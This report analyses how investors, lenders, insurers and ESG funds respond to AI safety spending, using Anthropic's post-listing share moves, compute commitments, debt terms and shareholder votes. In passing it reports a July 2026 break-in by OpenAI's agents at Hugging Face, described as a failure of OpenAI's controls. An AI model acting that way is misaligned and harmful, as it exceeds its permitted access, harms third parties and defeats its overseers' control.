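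The average analyst price target fell from about $156 on November 27 to $144 on December 3, partly because more analysts joined the average, so the drop does not necessarily reflect a penalty. HSBC started coverage on Monday with a target of $90 and a neutral rating. Baird started the same day at $125 with a favorable rating, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Both targets were below the existing average and would have lowered it even if no existing target had changed. Analysts at the banks that had arranged the listing were still in a quiet period until about December 14.

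Analysts' explanations of the first week's losses also left out safety costs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists the high valuation, the cost of data centers, share sales by insiders and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX warned that a slowdown in building data centers could slow Anthropic's development and therefore reduce its revenue and valuation. By the same logic, a slowdown for safety should reduce its valuation too, though she was presumably thinking of a slowdown much longer than six weeks.

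### The days after

If index funds had pushed Anthropic's share price above what other investors thought it was worth, the price should have fallen back once the funds finished buying. It dropped about 2% before trading opened on December 1 but ended that day at $110.76, its fourth daily gain in a row, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). By the close on December 3 it had reached $121.04. This makes it less likely that the effect of index buying was purely temporary, and it gives no sign that investors had second thoughts about the delay.

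The shares gained almost 14% in those three days, nearly as much as on the day of the announcement, although Anthropic announced no further delay. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributed the earlier losses mostly to sentiment, with investors uneasy about AI spending and Nvidia's leadership crisis. A stock recovering from such a slump can easily rise 15% without any safety news.

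Measuring the share price over a longer period would not necessarily give a clearer picture of how investors reacted to the delay. Around 303 million shares, held mainly by employees, were due to become available for sale from December 15, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*. A large sale then could lower the price whatever investors thought of the delay.

### Listed partners and suppliers

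Three earlier safety events in 2026 happened before either OpenAI or Anthropic had listed shares: the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; the September calls for slower development; and OpenAI's pause later that month. Public investors could react only by trading shares in companies connected to the developers, most of which are so large that even a strong reaction would be hard to see.

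Microsoft is the obvious one to check because it received about 27% of OpenAI in the 2025 recapitalization. Suppose OpenAI's September pause had reduced its value by 5%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would be a loss of about $63 billion, of which Microsoft's share would be $17 billion. Microsoft itself was worth about $3.6 trillion in late November, so its shares should have fallen by

$17 billion ÷ $3,600 billion = 0.5%

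Microsoft's shares fell 1.15% on November 30, and AskTraders could give no cause. A safety event would have to cut OpenAI's value by more than a fifth to lower Microsoft's shares by even 2% through its stake in OpenAI. This calculation excludes Microsoft's cloud sales to OpenAI, which could fall during a very long pause but would barely change during a short one.

Amazon shows the same problem with real prices. It owns about 15% of Anthropic, so Anthropic's fall of roughly 10% by midday on November 20 cost Amazon about $20 billion on paper. Amazon's shares were down less than 1% at that point, while Nvidia's had fallen about 6%, according to *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

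Alphabet's shares rose 7.35% on the day of Anthropic's delay, adding about $240 billion to its market value. Alphabet owns about 14% of Anthropic, so the rise in Anthropic's shares was worth roughly $27 billion to it. Alphabet also competes with Anthropic and could gain from a rival's late model. But investors can't have thought a six-week delay was worth most of the rest of the increase, so Alphabet must have risen mainly for other reasons.

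The effect of a delay at one developer would be hard to find in Nvidia's share price, because decisions by Nvidia's own board can also cause large changes. The shares jumped 31% when the company reinstated Huang as chief executive. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so its share price might otherwise be a good indicator of whether investors expect an industry-wide slowdown.

SoftBank is the most promising candidate because so much of its value depends on OpenAI. Its shares fell 14.5% on November 20, their worst day since August 2024, while the Nikkei fell 4.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Shares Fall 6% Pre-Market After Historic Nasdaq Debut*. If SoftBank normally moved one for one with the Nikkei, its abnormal return was about −10%. NDTV Profit attributes the fall to worries about SoftBank's spending on AI and its exposure to OpenAI. No safety delay happened that day,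 so SoftBank's shares can evidently fall sharply on doubts about OpenAI's finances alone. A similar fall after a pause would therefore not show that the pause caused it without other evidence, such as the exact timing.

The July break-in is also hard to interpret because it could have moved share prices in either direction. It showed that OpenAI's controls had failed, which might lower the value of its partners, but also that its agents were capable enough to break into another company, which might raise it. If the two effects roughly canceled out, the partners' shares would barely move even though investors cared about both.

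### What a larger study would need

Researchers usually deal with noisy prices by averaging over many events, as Andrews and Farboodi did with bond yields. Unrelated news pushes prices up on some days and down on others, so much of it cancels out in the average. With n independent events, the noise falls by a factor of √n. To detect an average effect at the usual standard, a study needs roughly

n = (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

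In the fire-prevention example, a good alignment program raised the company's value by a net 1%. Anthropic has announced one delay since it listed, but detecting an effect of that size would take about 180 separate delays if its shares stay as volatile as they were in their first week. If the standard deviation of their unexplained movements falls to 1.5%, nine delays would be enough.

Researchers could get a larger sample by including safety incidents and responsible AI announcements at all kinds of listed companies, but they would not be measuring how investors view safety spending. If shares fall after incidents, investors think incidents are expensive, but they might still refuse to pay for alignment research if they doubt that it prevents them.

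Announcements about responsible AI are even further from safety spending. A bank may publish AI principles and spend almost nothing on them, and companies can choose to make such announcements when business is going well. Safety delays are better evidence in this respect, because they cost money and can't easily be faked. To isolate safety spending, a study would ideally compare delays that companies chose for safety reasons with similar delays caused by something unrelated, such as a late shipment of chips. Investors would lose the same amount of time in both cases, so any difference in how the share price reacted would come closer to showing what they thought of the safety work.

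## Do debt, computing contracts and insurance make safety delays harder to afford?

A safety delay can strain a developer's finances even if no investor objects. Developers sign contracts for computing power years in advance, and they must pay on schedule whether or not a new model is ready to sell.

*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the *New York Times* tally of Anthropic's computing agreements, an outside estimate of $807 billion. Anthropic had redacted its own total in its October prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Two weeks later, the company disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, Observer reports.

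Anthropic can't avoid most of these payments by using fewer chips. In an earlier draft, it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and about 80% of that couldn't be canceled or was owed regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. If Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it has to pay the difference.

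About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use and can mostly cut back whenever they like. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could therefore strain its liquidity and make it more likely to default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit.

### What six weeks of idle chips would cost

Anthropic rents chips from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Six weeks, or about a month and a half, would cost

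1.5 × $3.1 billion = $4.65 billion

If a safety delay left a quarter of that capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $1.2 billion.

Anthropic could easily afford to leave the chips idle. It had about $96 billion in cash, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. The listing raised another $79.4 billion for the company itself, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, and the private sale to technology companies was worth $26 billion. The idle chips would cost about 0.6% of the roughly $200 billion total.

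The chips don't have to sit idle, either. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, or almost $7 for each dollar spent. Spare capacity might earn much less than that, but it would break even at $1 for each dollar spent.

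Safety researchers could use the chips too, though they might not be able to use every chip at short notice. By a generous estimate, all of Anthropic's safety work used $540 million in the first half of 2026, and the idle capacity in the example is worth more than twice that.

If Anthropic stayed six weeks behind for a year, slower growth could cost it $14 billion of revenue, about 12 times the cost of the idle capacity in the example.

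### What a longer slowdown would cost

Computing contracts are a much bigger obstacle to a slowdown that lasts years. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at its October run rate of $81 billion, the $70.7 billion due under these contracts in the year to September 2027 would take up 87% of a year's revenue. With other costs at about 45% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would lose roughly $26 billion a year.

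Anthropic's cash could cover losses of that size for several years, but the payments get bigger. About $447.5 billion falls due through 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). The payments due after September 2027 average about $116 billion a year, far more than its revenue in this example.

An industry-wide slowdown like the one Amodei proposed would not remove this problem, because every developer would still owe its suppliers. But revenue might keep growing, since customers are still finding new uses for existing models. A slowdown in AI progress would cause a debt problem only if it also slowed sales a lot.

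Anthropic has some ways to limit the cost of a delay. After early 2027 it can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts with 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost about $9 billion at the full monthly rate. But SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, which makes the capacity less dependable. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic tries to "err on the low side" when committing to computing power and buys more on the spot market if needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. That policy should make delays cheaper, although $900 billion is still a large commitment.

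He also said the commitments "don't seem so large" next to the company's cash and revenue. Mowshowitz is also not very worried about Anthropic's finances, and points out that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Both views depend on continued growth, which a long safety delay would put at risk.

### OpenAI's tighter budget

OpenAI has less room than Anthropic for a costly delay. Its latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026).

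The forecast for 2027 already assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion. If a safety delay cut revenue by 10% and OpenAI's costs stayed the same, the company would burn about $50 billion instead of $40 billion.

OpenAI's longer-term plan leaves little slack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a presentation in which the company expected to spend $856 billion on computing between 2026 and 2030, slightly more than its expected revenue of $840 billion. With another $262 billion of other spending, it would need $278 billion from sources other than revenue. These are forecasts, so OpenAI could cut some of the spending, but it has also signed large contracts, including the one for $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

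OpenAI expected that the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. After a long delay, it would need to raise more money from investors sooner and in a weaker position, as in 2024 and 2025, when investors made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. OpenAI still paused training twice in 2026, so this pressure evidently does not prevent short delays.

### What lenders ask for

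The clearest financial penalty for slower growth is in Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, which supplies many of its chips. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes, debt that the lender can exchange for shares, to help pay for leased equipment. According to a *Fortune* report summarized in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price.

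If Anthropic had issued all the notes, the higher rate would cost it an extra $1.7 billion a year. Alternatively, $42 billion of debt would convert into shares worth about $49 billion, at the expense of other shareholders. The published terms make no exception for revenue lost to a safety delay. If a delay made Anthropic miss the revenue conditions, its financing terms would therefore worsen, even if Broadcom thought the delay was wise.

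Other lenders finance Anthropic's chips through specially created companies that borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. In a $35 billion deal in June 2026, Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt, which has first claim on repayment and paid 5.75% interest. The junior lenders faced the risk that Anthropic would stop paying and received 8.5%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion*. A $63 billion deal followed in October, with junior debt yielding more than 10%.

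Broadcom's guarantee gives the senior lenders little reason to study Anthropic's safety work. The junior lenders have more reason, since an accident that shut Claude down could leave Anthropic unable to pay its rent. But a long safety delay could also hurt them, and they would not share in the profits if the delay produced a better model.

Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks. The interest rate depends on Anthropic's credit rating, from 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark for an A rating to 1.25 points for BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, a BBB− rating would cost it $75 million a year more in interest than an A rating. None of the reported terms depends on safety. Some corporate loans become cheaper if the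 borrower meets environmental targets, so banks could write a similar clause for AI safety if they could agree on something to measure.

When Anthropic arranged an earlier $2.5 billion credit line in 2025, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the banks' support reflected "the strength of our business and the resonance of our mission", according to Finance News Network's *Anthropic secures US$2.5bn credit facility as Wall Street deepens AI investment spree* (2025). Rao was speaking for the borrower, and banks often lend to a growing company to win more profitable work later. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the lenders, went on to lead Anthropic's stock market listing.

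### How rating agencies see Anthropic

Kroll Bond Rating Agency rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one step below investment grade. Anthropic had disclosed too little for a full financial model, so the agency used a risk scoring system with the company's revenue, adjusted operating income and own forecasts.

In July, the rating agency KBRA summarized how it assesses loans for AI computing. The considerations it lists include durable cash flow, power costs, competitive hardware and the chance of leasing the equipment to someone else, but not model safety. An analyst could still count safety under durable cash flow, because a serious accident might interrupt revenue. A voluntary delay might interrupt revenue too, so it would count against the company.

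Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published ratings of Anthropic by late November, but bond fund managers expected them to rate it in the double-B range as well. Blackstone, a major lender in the $63 billion deal, told investors to expect the same, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. This is reportedly because of Anthropic's enormous commitments, unproven profits and short history. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management also mentioned its "circular counterparty relationships", as several of its suppliers are also investors in the company.

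A double-B rating would shut Anthropic out of the $8.6 trillion market for investment-grade corporate bonds and limit it to a junk bond market about a fifth as large. To get a better rating, Anthropic mostly needs steady growth and reliable profits. Safeguards that help it keep corporate customers could contribute to both, but there is no evidence that long-term alignment research would.

### Insurance that barely exists

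Insurers could in principle encourage safety by charging safer companies lower premiums. A fire insurer can charge less for a factory with sprinklers because it has records of thousands of fires and knows roughly how much sprinklers help. AI insurers have only a short record of losses, and the technology keeps changing. So far they have mostly limited what they cover.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 US states for commercial general liability policies, which cover companies against claims for injury and damage, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers also sell dedicated AI policies, but some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain.

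That last exclusion would probably rule out every frontier model, however much its developer spent on safety, even though its wording rewards interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

Anthropic told investors that its existing insurance may be insufficient. It said that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic's customer contracts limit its liability, but it warned that these limits may not hold up against claims over autonomous agents' actions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From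 Autonomous AI Agents*.

OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for AI risks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the *Financial Times*. It considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, more than the cost of the idle chips in the earlier example. Money that a developer reserves for lawsuits can't also pay its expenses during a long delay.

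No insurer appears to have publicly offered a frontier developer better terms for doing more alignment research. If safety work cut the yearly chance of a full $300 million claim by 2 percentage points, the insurer would save an average of $6 million a year. Even if it passed all of that on as a discount, the money would pay for very little of the $10 billion alignment program in the fire-prevention example.

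The lack of insurance may give developers a reason to be careful, because they have to pay for accidents themselves. That incentive is limited, since limited liability protects their shareholders from losses larger than the company can pay. The AI insurance market could also develop as cyber insurance did. Insurers first covered cyberattacks unintentionally under general policies, then excluded them, and eventually sold separate cyber insurance. Cyber insurers now commonly ask about a customer's security before setting a price. AI insurers could do the same for safeguards and testing, where they can check the work and see whether claims fall. They would find it much harder to adjust premiums for research meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened and that they could not afford to cover.

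## Why does ESG investing have so little influence on frontier AI developers?

Lenders and insurers consider safety only where it affects their own losses, while ESG investors also consider a company's effects on workers, the public and the environment. ESG investors can choose which shares to own, vote at shareholder meetings, and press executives in private, but so far they have rarely used any of these tools to influence developers' alignment research.

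ESG funds mostly own listed shares, so until recently they also had few opportunities to influence frontier AI developers. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was private until November 2026, so most funds had no shares in either company to sell or vote. They could only try to influence Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, or the developers' listed partners, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

### What ESG ratings measure

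ESG funds usually buy ratings instead of investigating every company themselves. MSCI, one of the largest rating firms, grades companies from AAA to CCC. It judges them on the risks specific to their industry and on how well they manage those risks relative to their peers (Jose, 2025, *PLDT says MSCI ESG rating upgraded to 'BBB'*). For software and internet companies, the risks typically include data breaches, carbon emissions, poor corporate governance and trouble keeping skilled staff.

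Grading companies against their peers works badly for alignment. If every frontier developer did far too little, the comparison would not lower anyone's grade, and the least negligent could still get the highest one.

Sustainalytics, part of the research firm Morningstar, estimates how much ESG risk a company has left unmanaged. Its product governance category covers the quality and safety of what a company sells. An analyst could count safeguards against misuse in this category, but research on systems that nobody sells yet would fit poorly.

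The SASB standards, a third system, list the topics that companies in each industry should report on, and raters and fund managers use the resulting data. The list for software companies has six topics: the environmental footprint of hardware, data privacy and freedom of expression, data security, the workforce, intellectual property and competition, and systemic risks from technology disruptions. The measures for systemic risks mostly cover service outages and customer downtime, so a developer would do well on them even if its model pursued the wrong goal, as long as the service stayed online.

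None of these systems has an indicator designed for alignment research. Doubling or eliminating a long-term alignment budget would change a developer's rating only if an analyst noticed and counted the change under a broader category. Better indicators would not help much at first, because developers publish too little about their safety spending for raters to compare them.

### Why ESG funds own the big AI companies

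Most broad ESG index funds start from an ordinary stock index, drop companies such as tobacco and weapons makers, and give more weight to companies with good ESG ratings. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are usually among the largest holdings of such funds in the United States. They are among the largest companies in the market, and they have tended to rate well because they publish a lot of data and burn little fuel themselves.

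A fund that excluded them over AI safety would take a large financial risk. Suppose Alphabet makes up 5% of an index. When Alphabet's shares rose 7.35% on November 30, a fund that tracked the index without Alphabet would have missed about

5% × 7.35% = 0.37%

of return in a single day. Customers who chose the fund as an ethical version of the market might not forgive many days like that.

The sale would also do little to Alphabet, because plenty of other investors want AI shares.

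### What shareholders have asked for

A fund that keeps its shares can vote on other shareholders' proposals or file its own, but these are usually requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta receive the most proposals of the big technology companies. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends how funds should vote, reports that average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Meanwhile, the number of AI proposals reached double digits for the first time.

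The table lists the main AI proposals at these companies and Microsoft, with the sponsor in parentheses where known. The Alphabet results come mostly from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Report on customers' use of AI and cloud services to abuse human rights (religious investors) | Over 26% | Vote due December 8 |
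| Amazon | Report on data centers and climate goals | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on data centers and climate goals (Trillium) | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Meta | Report on data centers and climate goals | — | 6.9% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used in AI (National Legal and Policy Center) | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Meta | Report on risks from data used in AI (National Legal and Policy Center) | 9.9% | 10.2% |
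| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation (Vancity) | — | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight (SHARE, for a church pension plan) | — | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development (Inspire Investing) | — | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Create a worker-oriented AI advisory council | — | 0.001% |

Sponsors filed a different mix of proposals in 2026 than in 2025, and support for the proposals they repeated changed by less than two percentage points, so the fall in the average does not mean that investors lost interest.

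The best-known shareholder vote at Apple came in February 2024. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, proposed that the company report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and the proposal won 37.5% of the vote. The federation was mostly concerned about workers.

Nearly all of these votes were about the climate, training data, human rights, misinformation or jobs. None of the sponsors asked how much a company spends on alignment research, or what it would do if it lost control of a model. The audit committee proposal at Alphabet, which received 3.7% of the vote, came closest, because directors clearly responsible for AI would presumably hear about dangerous models too.

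That result may be weak evidence of how investors view AI oversight in general. Glass Lewis suggests that investors dislike overruling a board unless there is a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may think audit committees already have too much to do. Apparently none of these companies has ever held a vote on a well-designed proposal about safety spending, so nobody knows how much support one would get.

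### Do founders defeat the proposals?

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of the votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so they can defeat any proposal by themselves. This makes outside shareholders' views hard to see in the official results.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates those views by assuming that every Class B vote went against the shareholder proposals, and then removing those votes. For the proposal on AI data, shareholders cast 1,511 million votes in favor out of 12,370 million. Class B accounts for 8,358 million, so support among everyone else was roughly

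1,511 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 38%

By the same method, support was 29% for the misinformation report and 11.5% for audit committee oversight. All three proposals would still have failed. By contrast, an estimated 96% of the outside votes favored giving every share one vote. Outside shareholders are evidently willing to oppose the founders on issues they care about, but most did not care enough about these three proposals.

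Results at other companies also suggest that founder control is only part of the explanation. Amazon has no special founder shares, yet no shareholder proposal passed there either, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026). IBM has no controlling founder, and an AI proposal there got only 2.4% of the vote, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

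The biggest outside voters are index fund managers, and they have largely stopped supporting environmental and social proposals. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock backed about 4% of those it voted on worldwide, and Vanguard backed none in the United States. They said that many proposals were too prescriptive or had no financial merit. Although both firms own shares in almost every public company and so come closest to the universal owner described earlier, they have so far shown little interest in acting like one.

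### Politics and the right to file a proposal

Republican officials in several states have withdrawn public money from fund managers whose ESG policies they dislike, which gives those managers a reason to vote cautiously. Ordinary customers also withdrew almost $20 billion more from US sustainable funds in 2024 than they put in, according to Morningstar.

Shareholders also filed fewer proposals overall. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) counts 789 in 2026, down 17% from 951 a year earlier. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year. Opponents of ESG filed about a fifth of the proposals that came to a vote in 2026, and none of theirs passed.

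Investors don't divide over AI along the usual political lines, though. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, sponsored the most popular AI proposal at Alphabet. Two other conservative proposals there, on viewpoint diversity and content moderation, received about 0.2% of the vote each. Investors who reject conservative complaints about ESG will evidently support a conservative group's request about AI, so an alignment proposal might win votes from both sides of the ESG debate.

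Shareholder proposals may soon be much harder to file because the SEC has proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8. The rule, which dates from 1942, requires companies to print eligible proposals in their own voting materials unless one of 13 exceptions applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). This makes proposals very cheap for investors to file. The religious orders and other investors behind the 2025 human rights proposal at Microsoft held about $80 million of its shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That was roughly 0.002% of the company, but their proposal won more than 26% of the vote.

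Companies that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of their proxy materials used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether they could. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

Amazon's ballots show the effect of ending SEC staff review of most requests to exclude shareholder proposals. In 2025, the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed in five cases, sponsors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. However, Glass Lewis did not find that companies had become more aggressive in seeking exclusions. Alphabet sought to exclude one proposal in 2026, as it had in 2025, and Meta sought to exclude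 none.

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing its shareholder proposal rule and leaving such proposals to state law and each company's own rules. The agency's main legal argument is that the rule intrudes on state law without permission from Congress, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026). Sponsors could still present proposals at a meeting, but they would generally have to produce and distribute their own voting materials unless state law or the company's own rules gave them a right to be included in the company's, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. Many of the small investors who now file AI proposals could not afford to do this.

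The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has called the current shareholder proposal system a "tyranny of the minority". He points out that one person filed about 41% of the proposals that shareholders voted on in the latest season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. That success rate is ordinary, since only about 7% of all proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority. SHARE, the Canadian group behind the audit committee proposal at Alphabet, accuses Atkins of stripping shareholders of their rights.

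The rule was still in force in early November. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC decides. Other companies could make the same promise, but those most worried about such proposals have the least reason to.

### Pressure in private

Large investors often prefer to talk to a company's directors instead of voting against them. According to Reuters' *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024), Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares in 2024. It published its expectations on AI in August 2023.

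*Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, sets out the fund's position. The fund wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to put extra controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks, and outsiders to audit AI systems regularly. It also expects companies to be able to explain how their systems "align with human values and intent", which comes closer to alignment research than any of the shareholder proposals do.

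Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also support comprehensive regulation, which they expect to benefit the fund as a long-term, diversified owner.

The expectations set no minimum for safety spending and specify no penalty for companies that fall short. A year after publishing them, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that companies generally needed to do more, particularly to improve their boards' knowledge of AI. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has changed its safety work in response, though a company persuaded in private would probably have presented the change as its own idea.

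Even a very large fund has limited power at a company with founder shares. If Norges owned 1.5% of Alphabet's Class A shares, which together carry 41.1% of the votes, it would have

1.5% × 41.1% = 0.6%

of the total.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* identifies one case in which a shareholder proposal influenced the company. In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which it later cited as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. The evidence that a proposal led to the committee is thin, because the board acted about eight months before the vote and had other reasons to want such a committee, including regulators. The committee also met only once in 2025.

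Smaller investors have to work together. The human rights proposal at Microsoft now has 56 filers, who together hold more than $300 million of shares, almost four times the value filers held a year earlier. They are concerned about how military and other customers use Microsoft's technology. This is an important question about AI, but a perfectly aligned system could make the problem worse by doing exactly what its customers wanted.

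### What ESG investors have made of Anthropic

Anthropic's listing gave ESG investors their first chance to buy or reject shares in a company that presents safety as its purpose. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some may not invest if they find its ESG policies inadequate, according to Raimonde in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*.

Most of the public comment came before trading began. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the listing, and on November 10 it urged prospective investors to be cautious. Demand for the shares was still strong, so the warning had no visible effect.

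The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that researchers and investors were raising concerns about ESG risks in the company's business model and finances. Investors were already worried about its governance and transparency. An ESG analyst can therefore consider Anthropic high risk without thinking it spends too little on alignment.

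New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office oversees investments for the city's pension funds, said that a public benefit corporation could in theory strike the right balance between safety and growth. But he objected that Anthropic's founders have so much power that the structure "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. That arrangement also protects Anthropic's safety spending from shareholders who dislike it, but an ESG rater who follows the usual standards of good governance would mark the company down for it.

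An AI developer that does well on safety may do poorly on environmental criteria. Blaine Townsend of Bailard, a wealth management firm, told Raimonde that he checks whether an AI company discloses its water use, its energy demand, and whether its data centers burden already polluted communities. According to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, Anthropic reportedly signed a $3.4 billion deal in September for gas-fired engines to power data centers. A rater could reasonably give it a poor environmental score for that. Averaging that score with a good safety score would produce a middling grade from which investors could learn little about either.

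Since the listing, no major rater or ESG fund appears to have taken a public position on Anthropic's alignment research. Some ESG funds may own its shares before any rater or fund takes a position, because ESG indexes usually choose their companies from an ordinary index, and MSCI's global indexes now include Anthropic. Funds based on the S&P 500 will have to wait at least a year because S&P requires a record of profits, according to Asianet Newsable.

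### Could ESG investing matter more?

If OpenAI also lists its shares, ESG investors will have another frontier developer to scrutinize. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses, so they would be easier to compare with each other than Anthropic is with a much larger company like Alphabet, where AI safety is a small part of the business. An ESG rater could then ask both developers how much of their research computing goes to safety work, and publish the answers.

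Some researchers in sustainable finance already look beyond privacy and carbon. *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) describes how Caldecott and Jakob Thomä assessed Anthropic before it listed. They use a set of thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. One threshold covers AI agents acting beyond oversight, which is close to what alignment researchers study. Others concern jobs, elections, surveillance, young people's mental health and financial stability. If a rater gave eight such areas equal weight, loss of control would count for an eighth of the score, however serious it might be.

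Proxy advisers could also influence shareholder votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) finds that proposals did much better when ISS, the largest adviser, recommended them. This doesn't prove that ISS's advice changed votes, since it may recommend proposals that investors already like. But persuading one adviser would be easier than persuading hundreds of funds.

Outside votes might count in one decision at Anthropic, whether to dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the founders can dissolve it only if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. ESG funds could campaign against dissolution, but they might still lose. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees.

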